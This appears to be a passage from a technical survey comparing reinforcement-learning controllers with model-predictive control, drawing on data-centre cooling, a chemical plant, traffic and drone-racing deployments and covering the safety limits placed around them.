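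Google reported that the power needed per unit of cooling improved by 12% when direct control began and by about 30% nine months later. Both figures are company claims that compare the plant with its own performance before the system took over. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth in savings to training data, which rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples over the same period. That is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the policy's effect from changes in weather, server load or equipment, such as the repair of a faulty valve.

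The system achieved this gain even though the engineers had confined it to a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local checks rejected an action or how often the staff took back control, which would be more useful for an assurance argument.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, published a much fuller account of a later system, BCOOLER. They tested it on a university chiller plant that served several campus buildings and on a plant that cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER had to learn from each plant's records and from its own time in control.

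In Markov decision process terms, each state was a set of 50 sensor readings that the team selected from 176. Each action had 12 parts, including water temperatures, a flow rate, a pressure and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes. The team and the building managers specified 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. BCOOLER could guarantee the limits on actions by checking each setpoint before sending it, but it could only predict whether later readings, such as a water temperature, would stay within their limits.

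A neural network made those predictions from the 50 readings and 12 proposed settings. One of its 25 outputs was the average power the plant would use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that sensor readings with set limits would reach in that time. Luo and colleagues trained ten copies of the network with different starting weights and a different order of training data, and treated disagreement among the copies as a sign of uncertainty.

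Every five minutes, BCOOLER went through four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
2. The ten networks predicted the energy use and the 24 sensor values for each combination.
3. It discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. It ranked the rest by energy use and normally sent the best one to the plant.

If μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, the filter for an upper limit was

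keep the action only if μ(sensor value) + σ(sensor value) ≤ limit

and among the remaining actions BCOOLER chose the one with the lowest

μ(energy) + σ(energy)

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. For one combination of settings, the networks predict a peak of 6.9 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum is 7.1, so BCOOLER keeps the combination. For another, they predict 7.1 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3. The prediction alone is within the limit, but the sum is 7.4, so BCOOLER drops it. BCOOLER also adds the standard deviation when it compares energy use. It chooses a combination with a predicted 410 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 20 over one with a predicted 400 and a standard deviation of 45, because 430 is less than 445.

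For 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, BCOOLER subtracted the uncertainty in energy instead of adding it, to collect data about settings that might use less energy. In this example, it would then choose the second combination, at 355 against 390. The filter on sensor limits still applied.

Luo and colleagues say that the filter works only if the predictions are right. Disagreement among the ten networks is a useful warning, but all ten were trained on data from the same plant and could make the same mistake. For instance, if the data contain no example of a pump failing on a hot afternoon, the networks could agree on a prediction that is badly wrong.

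The trial therefore had other safeguards as well. The building's control system could modify an unsafe action before passing it to the equipment. The existing rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to those rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. DeepMind's team and the building-system provider could also turn it off at any time, and only a person at Trane could turn it back on.

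### What BCOOLER saved

For about three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and the same weekly pattern of demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects weren't attributed to the other. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand and compared the two controllers within each group.

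BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13% less at the other. This is much better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison. The existing rules were also a fair baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial.

The figures are still uncertain. Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for either, and three months of alternate days provide only about 45 days per controller, some of which had similar weather and are therefore not fully independent. The team also retrained the networks every day during the test, so the savings can't be attributed to any single frozen policy. The measured savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes made during the test and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons, but they could not separate these in the time available.

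BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low demand. When the plant was close to full capacity, it had fewer choices and saved less. Luo and colleagues averaged the savings by weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it. If the differences they averaged were percentages, as their breakdown by weather and demand suggests, the reduction in the energy bill could be smaller than the headline figure. For example, if a plant spends half its time using 100 kilowatts and half using 300, a policy that saves 20% at the lower level and 5% at the higher one has a time-weighted saving of 12.5% but cuts total energy by only 8.75%. The figure might be lower still for a summer in a hot climate.

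BCOOLER kept sensor readings within the comfort and safety limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Some violations happened because the managers had set limits that neither controller could meet. Matching the existing rules is probably good enough for an office, but it would not be for a plant where a single violation could injure somebody.

### What went wrong during the trials

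At first, the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand alone, because many settings had hardly changed in months of records under the old rules. Their average prediction error was acceptable, but they were useless for control because they predicted nearly the same energy use whatever BCOOLER did.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by writing tests based on engineering knowledge. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting and checked whether the prediction moved as it should. For example, running two chillers instead of one should increase energy use when demand is low and reduce it when demand is high. They tested a few dozen such relationships and used the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new version. They also reduced the number of inputs and stopped training on the old records, though these held about ten times as much data as BCOOLER had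 generated itself. Logged data had been one reason to use reinforcement learning, but most of it was of little use here.

The limits were also hard to write, because building managers could recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them and BCOOLER had to hand back control. Others prohibited actions that the existing rule-based controller took routinely. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane's engineers to relax them.

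The team wrote a conventional rule to choose how many chillers to run and left the other decisions to BCOOLER. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this choice required planning two hours ahead, but the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

Sensors also drifted. In one case, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, whose reading had to stay at or below 45 °F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F on the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it is if the pipe's thermometer is right. If the chiller's thermometer is right instead, the water is 2 °F above the limit even though the pipe's reading is within it.

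These trials took a lot of engineering. Luo and colleagues conclude that no standard reinforcement learning algorithm would have worked without substantial changes, many of which required detailed knowledge of cooling plants. A checklist of data faults from the first building made work on the second quicker, but the trials are still much stronger evidence that learning can save energy than that it saves engineers' time.

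### Did Google use reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao never call Google's 2018 system reinforcement learning. They describe networks that predict the results of possible actions and a search for the safe one that uses the least energy, which could also describe model predictive control with a learned model. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) therefore does not count the system as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning. He counts BCOOLER, but as two field trials rather than a lasting rollout.

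Luo and colleagues, however, say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". Many of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so their statement is close to the public source that Rawat asks for. Rawat is also not entirely consistent, since he writes in the same passage of his survey that BCOOLER built on "earlier reinforcement learning" at Google. Google's system probably used reinforcement learning in the same sense as BCOOLER, although "similar" leaves the details open.

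BCOOLER is reinforcement learning in a fairly thin sense. Its estimates covered only 15 minutes, or three decisions, and estimating an action's value over such a short period is nearly the same as planning ahead with MPC. It counts as reinforcement learning mostly because it tried actions on the plant, learned from the results and changed its policy every day. For safety, the label matters less than the checks around the networks, which either kind of controller would need.

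### Meta's airflow setpoint

Meta chose to train in a simulator because experiments on a live data centre are risky. One miscalculation could, for example, cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022). Meta's engineers built a physics-based model of the building, its equipment and its control rules, and could use it to test either learned policies or MPC.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy with a single output, the amount of outside air that fans supplied to cool the servers. Most of the company's data centres used outside air for cooling at the time. The limits on the air's temperature and relative humidity stayed fixed, at 18 to 30 °C and 13 to 80%.

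Training started from a real situation in the plant's records. The procedure tried a range of airflows in the simulator, calculated the reward for each and kept the best ones. It then trained the policy to choose those airflows in similar situations. The simulator could also produce weather and server loads that had never occurred at the site, so training covered some rare conditions before they arose, provided the simulator represented them correctly.

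Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region in 2021. It reports that the policy cut supply-fan energy by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and that temperatures stayed within their limits. These are company claims about one region, and the 20% covers only the fans, so it isn't comparable with BCOOLER's savings for a whole chiller plant. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so cutting airflow by about 7% is enough to save 20% of the energy. The old airflow rule used only a few inputs, and Meta doesn't report how a retuned version would have performed.

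Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says that the company has since extended the method beyond the pilot to its air-cooled data centres and no longer considers it an experiment. The only savings it reports are from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the extension doesn't cover them.

Meta's approach also weakens one of the arguments for reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues liked the method because it avoided the physical model that MPC needs. Meta built such a model anyway, including the building's geometry and materials, to avoid learning on the live plant. Operators seem to have to either build a model or let the controller learn on the live plant. Once they have an accurate model, MPC is a much stronger alternative to reinforcement learning.

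### A distillation column in Japan

The longest continuous record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In one distillation column, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. The company chose this column because neither PID nor more advanced conventional control had managed to do both, and it kept the PID loops that already worked.

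Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-equipment company Yokogawa, describes the policy's rollout. Engineers from ENEOS and Yokogawa first built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. They reviewed its behaviour and went back to training when they couldn't explain an action or see an energy benefit. For the next six months the policy only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then took control within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop dangerous operations) stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

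In early 2022 the policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product below specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the policy had worked for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and a maintenance shutdown, and that ENEOS had formally adopted it. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS.

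All these results are company claims. The companies also report a 40% reduction in steam, but that is relative to operators who turned valves by hand, and it covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The record is still impressive because it covers four years of changing weather, changing raw material and regular maintenance, far longer than most learned controllers have run. The record shows less about rare accidents, because interlocks and operators were there to deal with them, and the companies don't say how often either had to act.

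The controller is probably not deep RL. It uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Kernel methods judge a new situation by its similarity to reference situations, in its simplest form as

estimated value = w₁ × (similarity to situation 1) + w₂ × (similarity to situation 2) + …

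and learning adjusts the weights. No deep network is necessary. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a closely related algorithm that combines a kernel approximation with a way of splitting up the possible actions, so that it can learn from fewer samples. The Yokkaichi column is therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning in a factory, but it shouldn't count as a success for deep neural networks.

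### Traffic on Interstate 24

A traffic jam can form without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of slow traffic travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steady speed can absorb part of the wave, which helps the drivers behind it as well.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium tried this with 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. These are the cars with learned cruise control and hand-set thresholds from Tang and colleagues' survey. The test ran for five morning rush hours, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), on a stretch of road with almost 300 cameras. The vehicles had level 2 automation, so a human driver had to supervise and be ready to take over.

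The consortium tested several controllers, some based on mathematical models of traffic and others on AI. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learned controllers of this kind, trained on recorded driving data. Because the test involved several controllers and lasted only five mornings, smoother traffic that week would not by itself show that the learned controllers had caused it. Five mornings are also far too few to measure an effect on serious crashes.

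*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the use of reinforcement learning on the same motorway, where several learned controllers work together to choose the speed limits on electronic signs. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses camera recordings of individual vehicles from a 4.2-mile section to assess how well the signs warn drivers in advance. Because drivers still operate their own cars and can respond to what they see, a badly chosen limit poses less risk, but the policy's effect is also harder to measure.

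### Power grids

Power grids seem well suited to deep RL because operators keep detailed records, costs are measurable, and the settings can be combined in far more ways than anyone could cover with rules. A policy might choose which lines to connect, how much power each generator produces or when batteries charge.

Mistakes on a power grid can spread. If an overloaded line disconnects, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Rawat advises against live exploration where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible and no guardrail would catch it. His table of confirmed deployments covers nine fields, from video compression to building cooling, but not electricity grids.

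A simulator is the obvious place to train a grid policy, but a policy that does well there may be exploiting errors in the model, as Zhao and colleagues' cooling policies did in Brisbane. A cautious grid operator could begin with recommendations, as Google and ENEOS did. This would reduce the risk of a bad action, but it wouldn't suit protective equipment that has to react faster than a person can read a recommendation.

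### How much authority the policies have

| System | What the policy sets | What can limit or overrule it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment and settings | Local control system, operators | Direct control at several sites in 2018 (company claim) |
| BCOOLER | Cooling setpoints and equipment to run; a fixed rule sets the number of chillers | Building control system, operators, Trane, DeepMind | Three-month trials at two sites |
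| Meta data centres | Supply airflow | Meta's accounts don't specify | Continuing service at air-cooled sites (company claim) |
| ENEOS distillation column | Two valves | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operators | Continuing service for over four years (company claim) |
| I-24 vehicles | Cruise-control commands | Hand-set thresholds, the driver | Five-day road test in 2022 |
| I-24 speed limits | Limits on electronic signs | Drivers control their own speed | Field deployment, with reports in 2024 and 2025 |
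| Power grids | Lines, generators or batteries, in principle | Grid operators and protective equipment | None among Rawat's confirmed deployments |

Rawat found that reinforcement learning has similarly narrow authority outside physical plants. His chapter on field use leaves out robotics and games and looks mainly at online services, logistics and pricing. At the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, reinforcement learning estimates the future value of having a driver in a particular place, and a conventional optimiser uses the estimates to assign drivers to passengers. Meta's advertising system uses it to tune the parameters of an existing bidding formula, and only the tuned formula goes into service. A hotel chain in China used it to set a target average discount, and an ordinary optimiser decided how many rooms to offer at each rate. The managers accepted the system partly because they already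 understood the average discount.

Even a policy with wider scope can have a familiar structure. DeepStock, which decides how much stock to order for Alibaba's Tmall shopping site, manages more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its deep network chooses a target stock level, and a standard formula turns this into an order:

order = target stock − (stock on hand + stock on its way), or zero if that is negative

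DeepStock's results also show that a pilot can overstate the gain from a full rollout. In a 2024 pilot on a hand-picked tenth of international products, it cut the time that stock sat in warehouses by 9.5 days. When Alibaba extended it to all products in 2025, the company estimated a reduction of one day for international products and two days for domestic ones. Those smaller reductions may still be worth a great deal across a million combinations. Meta's 20% and Google's 12% also come from early stages of a rollout, although Google's figure later went up.

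Almost all the deployments Rawat counts as confirmed come from a few large organisations, including Google, Meta, Alibaba, DiDi, OpenAI and DeepMind. He attributes this to three conditions they share: they make the same kind of decision so often that a small improvement pays for the engineering, they record every decision in detail, and they already have a good controller to fall back on. A single hospital or office block rarely meets all three.

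The concentration may be less extreme than it looks, because Rawat counts only cases with adequate public documentation, and large technology companies publish more than factories do. His table omits the Yokkaichi column, for example, which belongs to a rubber manufacturer. Companies also have little reason to write about failed pilots, so the published record probably makes learned policies look more successful than they are. Neither problem much affects the finding about narrow authority, since a company that had given a learned policy full control of a plant would have good reason to announce it.

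## The case for conventional controllers

Most plants that adopted learned policies also kept their conventional controllers, so a control engineer can fairly ask how much the learned policies added. Many control engineers prefer to start from an explicit model, a set of equations that predicts how the machine will respond to each action. They can inspect the model, put the machine's limits directly into the calculation, compute how much error the controller will tolerate and trace a fault to its cause, all of which is much harder with a trained network.

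A rack of servers makes a simple example. Suppose the difference between its temperature and the target grows by 1% a step without cooling, and the controller supplies cooling in proportion to that difference:

next difference = 1.01 × difference − 0.0425 × difference = 0.9675 × difference

The difference shrinks by about 3% a step and will die out as long as the multiplier stays below 1. If the cooler lost three quarters of its strength, the multiplier would be 0.9994, and the rack would be only just stable. Engineers call this allowance a stability margin and can calculate it before they switch anything on. Real machines rarely have equations this simple, and their margins usually hold only near the operating point the engineers analysed.

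Faults are easier to trace because engineers can check the model's predictions. If the rack warms faster than predicted, they look for a fault in the model, a sensor or the cooler. If the prediction was right but the action was bad, they look at the objective and limits they wrote. A network that outputs only an action gives them no prediction to check.

### How model-predictive control works

A PID loop can cap its own output, but it can't plan for a temperature limit that the process will reach in two hours, as model-predictive control (MPC) can. According to *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013), the idea dates from 1963 and became useful in the 1970s in chemical plants, which change slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up.

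At each step, the controller looks for the sequence of N actions u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that solves this problem:

minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to:

- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), the model's prediction of the next state;
- every action u(k) stays within the actuators' limits;
- every state x(k) stays within its permitted range;
- the final state x(N) lies in a chosen terminal set.

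The stage cost ℓ penalises each step, for instance for energy use and distance from the target. The terminal cost F stands in for whatever happens after the plan ends. The controller then repeats a short loop:

1. Measure or estimate the present state.
2. Solve the problem from that state.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Move the whole window forward by one step and start again.

The window that moves forward is called the receding horizon, and its length matters a lot. Suppose a room is at 24 °C, its limit is 25 °C, and its cooling unit can lower the temperature by at most 1 °C an hour. A crowded meeting in the third hour will add 3 °C, and there is no other source of heat. A controller that minimises energy and plans one hour ahead leaves the cooling off for the first two hours, and the room then reaches 26 °C even with the cooling at full power. With a two-hour horizon, the controller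 cools the room by 1 °C in the second hour, and the temperature peaks at the 25 °C limit.

If the model and limits are linear and the costs are quadratic, the calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The *C21 MPC Lecture Notes* classify the general case as a nonlinear program, which can take much longer to solve and may produce a plan that isn't the best one.

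### What engineers can prove about it

The one-hour controller stayed within its limits until it reached a state from which no permitted action could keep it within them. A controller with recursive feasibility avoids this, because if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Grüne shows that recursive feasibility is guaranteed if, from every state in the terminal set, some permitted action keeps the system inside the set. The simplest such set is a single resting point that the machine can hold indefinitely.

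Stability means that the system approaches its target and stays close to it if it starts close. The proof needs a stage cost that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, plus a condition on the terminal cost. From every state in the terminal set, an action that keeps the system there must also satisfy

F(next state) − F(state) ≤ −ℓ(state, action)

Let V be the cost of the best plan from the present state. After one step, the controller could reuse the rest of its old plan and add one action at the end. By the condition above, the extra action costs no more than it saves in F, so the new plan costs at least ℓ less than the old one. V therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the target. (The full proof also needs an upper bound on V.)

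Many engineers leave out the terminal set and terminal cost because a suitable pair can be hard to find. The system can still be stable without them if the horizon is long enough. Grüne computes a number α from bounds on the plan's cost, and the system is stable if α is above zero. The total cost in operation is then at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost, so with α = 0.8 it is at most 25% higher. As the horizon grows, α approaches 1.

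All these results apply to what Grüne calls nominal MPC, which assumes that the model's error is small enough to ignore. They guarantee little about a machine that behaves differently from its model. Replanning helps because each new plan starts from the measured state, but an unexpected disturbance can still push the system into a state from which no plan can recover it.

Robust MPC allows for a stated amount of model error. If the model's temperature predictions can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C, for example, the controller can plan to stay below 24.5 °C so that the room stays below 25 °C. The guarantee depends on that 0.5 °C bound, which an engineer has to justify with data, and a larger bound leaves less room to save energy. MPC also needs the full state, so a plant with few sensors needs an estimator, whose errors must also be allowed for.

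### Learning a model or learning a policy

An engineer without a model can use data to fit one and compute a controller from it, or to train a policy directly, as most deep RL does. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) compares these options on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which Recht considers the simplest nontrivial control problem.

In LQR, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares. If the engineer knows the system, the best long-run policy is to multiply the state by a fixed gain K. For the server rack, let a be the growth factor (1.01 above) and suppose the cost weights squared cooling 1,000 times as heavily as squared temperature difference. The gain then comes from the Riccati equation:

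M = 1 + a²M − a²M² / (1000 + M)

K = aM / (1000 + M)

With a = 1.01, M is about 43.9 and K is about 0.0425, the gain in the first example.

In Recht's first test, a controller pushed an object along a line. He applied ten random pushes, fitted a linear model to the results and computed the controller's gain as if the model were exact. The model was correct to three digits and the controller was nearly optimal. Policy-gradient training needed thousands of times as many samples. However, a model-free method that estimated the action-value function Q also succeeded with ten samples, so the test isn't evidence against all model-free methods.

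Recht explains the gap by how much information each method gets from a step. If the state has d components, each step gives d equations for fitting a model but only one for fitting the Q-function. Policy-gradient training uses the reward as a single score and relies on random variation to identify changes that improve it.

His second test was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each of which heated up by 1% a step, like the rack, and warmed its neighbours. The methods without a model still did badly with ten times as much data, and the one that had succeeded with ten samples now did worse than random search. But controllers that treated the fitted model as exact also often failed to stabilise the system.

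The rack shows how this can happen. If the engineer's data suggest a = 0.95 instead of 1.01, an error of 6%, the Riccati equation gives a gain of about 0.0089. The multiplier on the fitted model is then 0.941, which looks comfortably stable, but on the real rack it is 1.001, so the temperature slowly diverges.

Recht's remedy has three steps: fit a rough model, use statistics to bound its error, and choose a controller that works for every system within the bound. For LQR, he and his colleagues proved that the extra cost compared with the best controller shrinks roughly in proportion to

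√((number of states + number of actions) / number of samples)

so four times as much data halves it. Recht concludes that in continuous control "machine learning seems best suited for model fitting rather than for direct control".

This argument is strong for plants where the data must come from the plant itself, but weaker for machines with a good simulator, such as the ANYmal robot, because simulated samples are easy to generate. LQR also favours model-based methods, since the system being controlled is linear and the engineer fits a linear model to it. Recht answers that a method which fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw, and that engineers work hard to make real systems behave almost linearly.

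### A server floor after three hours of exploration

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) tried a similar approach on a real server floor at Google. Dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, blew cooled air at the servers. In the existing system, each unit had its own hand-tuned PID controllers. Because these worked independently, some units could run at full power while others did very little.

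The team let every fan and valve take small random steps within a range that past data suggested was safe. After three hours, they fitted a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of readings. They built some knowledge of the layout into the model by making each sensor's reading depend only on nearby units and giving similar parts of the floor the same coefficients. Every 30 seconds, the controller optimised a plan with about 1,200 variables and carried out the first step.

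Lazic and colleagues ran the new controller for a day with the same kind of temperature target as the PID system and compared it with a week of PID control. The new controller cost 6% less to run. A second version, which directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers, cost about 9% less. PID was still cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

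The saving is uncertain because the tests were short, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer ones. They also compared costs only at times and places where readings were close to their targets, about 74% of the data in the first comparison. This is a fair way to compare efficiency, but it excludes the larger deviations, which matter most for safety.

More data didn't guarantee a better model. The team also fitted a model to a week of PID records, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration, and the resulting controller cost about 7% more to run than the one based on exploration. The PID system had kept the floor so steady that its records contained little information about the effects of other settings. BCOOLER's developers had the same problem with their plant's old records.

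Lazic and colleagues call their system reinforcement learning because it learned by trying actions. But it has no trained policy. An optimiser chooses each action using a model whose coefficients an engineer can read, so for safety purposes the system is much closer to conventional MPC. However, its strict limits covered only the fans and valves. Temperature was a target in the cost function, so the optimiser could exceed it if doing so lowered the total cost. The trial shows that a learned model can be useful and need few resources, but the system lacked the guarantees that MPC can offer.

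### The cost of models and computation

People who favour learned policies reply that somebody has to build a model for each site and update it as the equipment ages. Three hours of exploration were enough on the server floor because a linear model was accurate over the narrow range in which the floor operated. A chiller plant or a walking robot is harder to model, and Lazic and colleagues expected that even their floor might need further exploration as conditions changed.

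The optimisation can also be too slow, particularly when it includes on-off choices. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) simulates a plant with several chillers and a tank that stores cold water for use when electricity is expensive. The number of possible on-off sequences grows so fast with the horizon that the paper uses rules of thumb to simplify the MPC problem. It then compares MPC with a policy trained by reinforcement learning with fitted functions instead of a deep network.

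In Guo and colleagues' comparison, model predictive control (MPC) and a learned policy each saved 16–18% over a rule-based controller. The learned policy needed almost no computation in operation but switched chillers on and off more often. MPC had perfect forecasts, which no real plant has, while the learned policy had none. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the comparison is exactly like for like, and the similar savings give no clear reason to prefer either controller.

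### Why reinforcement learning won at drone racing

The best evidence against model predictive control (MPC) comes from the laboratory that built the Swift drone. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC on the same track. One form, trajectory tracking, follows a precomputed schedule of the drone's ideal position at every moment. The other, contouring control, follows a path but adjusts the timing as the drone flies. The team designed all three controllers with the same simple flight model, then tested them on that model, on a more realistic one and on a real drone.

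| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

MPC was slightly faster than reinforcement learning when its model was right, but much less reliable when the model was wrong. To test whether reinforcement learning is simply a better optimiser, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the same timetable-following objective that MPC used. This policy followed the timetable less accurately than MPC, and both controllers did badly in the realistic simulator.

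They then kept the training method the same and changed the objective. The new reward had no timetable:

reward = (previous distance to the next gate) − (present distance to it) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

with 10 points deducted for a crash and 10 added for finishing. Even without domain randomisation, a policy trained on this reward passed every gate in the realistic simulator, while one trained to follow the timetable failed. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it could optimise a better objective.

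A timetable that uses all of the drone's power leaves none in reserve. If the battery voltage drops and the drone falls behind, the controller still steers towards the planned position, so the drone may cut a corner and hit a gate. A policy trained on progress towards the gate has no schedule to catch up with. MPC normally needs the timetable or path because its solvers can't handle the gate-progress objective well enough to run in real time.

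This is a convincing explanation of the racing result, but it doesn't make the learned policy the safer choice. In earlier work, engineers made trajectory tracking reliable by planning with less thrust than the drone could produce, and it then succeeded on every attempt, at 6.12 seconds a lap. An operator who minds crashes more than losing 0.77 seconds would choose that controller over the learned policy, which succeeded 85% of the time. A later version of the policy completed all 15 laps on a more powerful drone, but 15 laps is a small sample, and a motion-capture system gave the drone near-perfect knowledge of its position.

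### Comparisons and hybrids in 2025 and 2026

Newer results still favour different methods on different machines. *Race to Recovery* (2026), on driving at the limit of tyre grip, reports that reinforcement learning has overtaken MPC in racing and drifting. One of its main examples is a policy that set superhuman lap times in the video game Gran Turismo after being trained with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for hitting walls. This supports Song and colleagues' explanation, although success in a game is weak evidence about real cars.

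Learned policies have done less well on calmer systems. In the Brisbane simulation, an engineer's timed rule saved about twice as much as deep RL, and on the EXL-50U tokamak a learned policy was about as accurate as PID. Neither was a field trial of deep RL against a well-tuned MPC controller on the same plant, which would be the most useful comparison for a plant owner.

Engineers can also combine MPC with reinforcement learning. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys and classifies the combinations. The simplest is to learn the model and use MPC to choose the actions, as on the server floor. PACMAN's density and rotation controller also uses MPC with a learned model, but without reinforcement learning.

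Another hybrid learns the terminal cost, so that MPC minimises

cost of the next N steps + learned estimate of all later costs

Recht points out that in model predictive control, a better estimate of the cost beyond the horizon allows a shorter horizon, which makes the optimisation faster. The engineer can still put strict limits on the next N steps. But the stability proof needs a terminal cost that falls by at least the stage cost at each step, and a trained network used as the terminal cost may not satisfy this condition.

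Recht describes a version by Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli that comes closer to a guarantee. Their controller drove a radio-controlled car around a track and recorded the cost of finishing from every state it passed through. It gave states it had never visited an infinite cost, so the visited states became its terminal set, and each new plan had to end in a state from which the car had already driven on successfully. After a few laps, the controller drove better than a human operator. The method assumes that a state that was safe on an earlier lap is still safe, which may stop being true as tyres wear or the track gets wet.

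### Where each case is strongest

Conventional control has the stronger case for machines that change slowly, stay close to a known operating point and have limits that engineers can write down. Many heating systems and chemical processes are like this. If engineers can collect data only from the live plant, fitting a simple model also takes far fewer risky experiments than training a policy. There are exceptions, such as the ENEOS distillation column, where conventional control had fallen short.

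Learned policies have a stronger case than conventional controllers on machines that are easy to simulate but hard to plan for in real time, such as legged robots and racing drones. Physical contact and air turbulence make any simple model of these machines wrong, and scoring how well they do a task is easier than planning a path for them. The case is stronger still when decisions must come within milliseconds and a crash does little damage.

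Choosing a controller is hardest for machines that fall into both groups, such as a large drone over a crowd or a fusion reactor. They can be too fast or complicated for an accurate planning model, and a mistake would be too serious to justify relying on a policy backed only by test results.

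## The case for learned policies inside independent safety limits

Some engineers would let a learned policy control a fast or dangerous machine if a simpler, independent component can overrule it. Local control systems could do this in Google's data centres and the BCOOLER trials. The safety argument then depends on the independent component rather than on trust in the policy. That component needs a good model of the machine, working sensors and a safe fallback action.

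### Limits imposed in training

Designers can put limits into the training itself. A constrained Markov decision process has the five parts of an ordinary one plus a cost c(s, a), which the designer keeps separate from the reward, and a cap d. Training looks for the policy with

the highest average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

among the policies for which

the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … is at most d

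In the simplest case, c is 1 on any step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. Designers who want to cap the number of violations do not discount the cost.

One common training method scores a policy by

return − λ × (total cost − d)

Training raises the penalty λ while the average cost is above the cap and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average is under the cap. The engineer chooses how many violations to accept, and training finds the penalty that holds the policy to that number. With a fixed penalty, the engineer has to guess what size will achieve this.

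A cap on the average is still weak protection because it doesn't limit how many violations can happen in one day. Suppose a plant's cap is 0.1 violations a day. A policy that breaks a limit once every ten days satisfies the cap, and so does one that breaks a limit ten times on one day in every hundred and never on the others. If the equipment can survive up to three violations a day, only the second policy damages it.

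A designer can cap something more relevant, such as the probability of more than three violations in a day. Setting d to zero is stricter still, because costs are never negative, so an average of zero rules out violations. But training can only estimate these quantities from a finite number of runs, usually in a simulator. A policy with no violations in those runs can still cause one on the real plant, and nothing would stop it.

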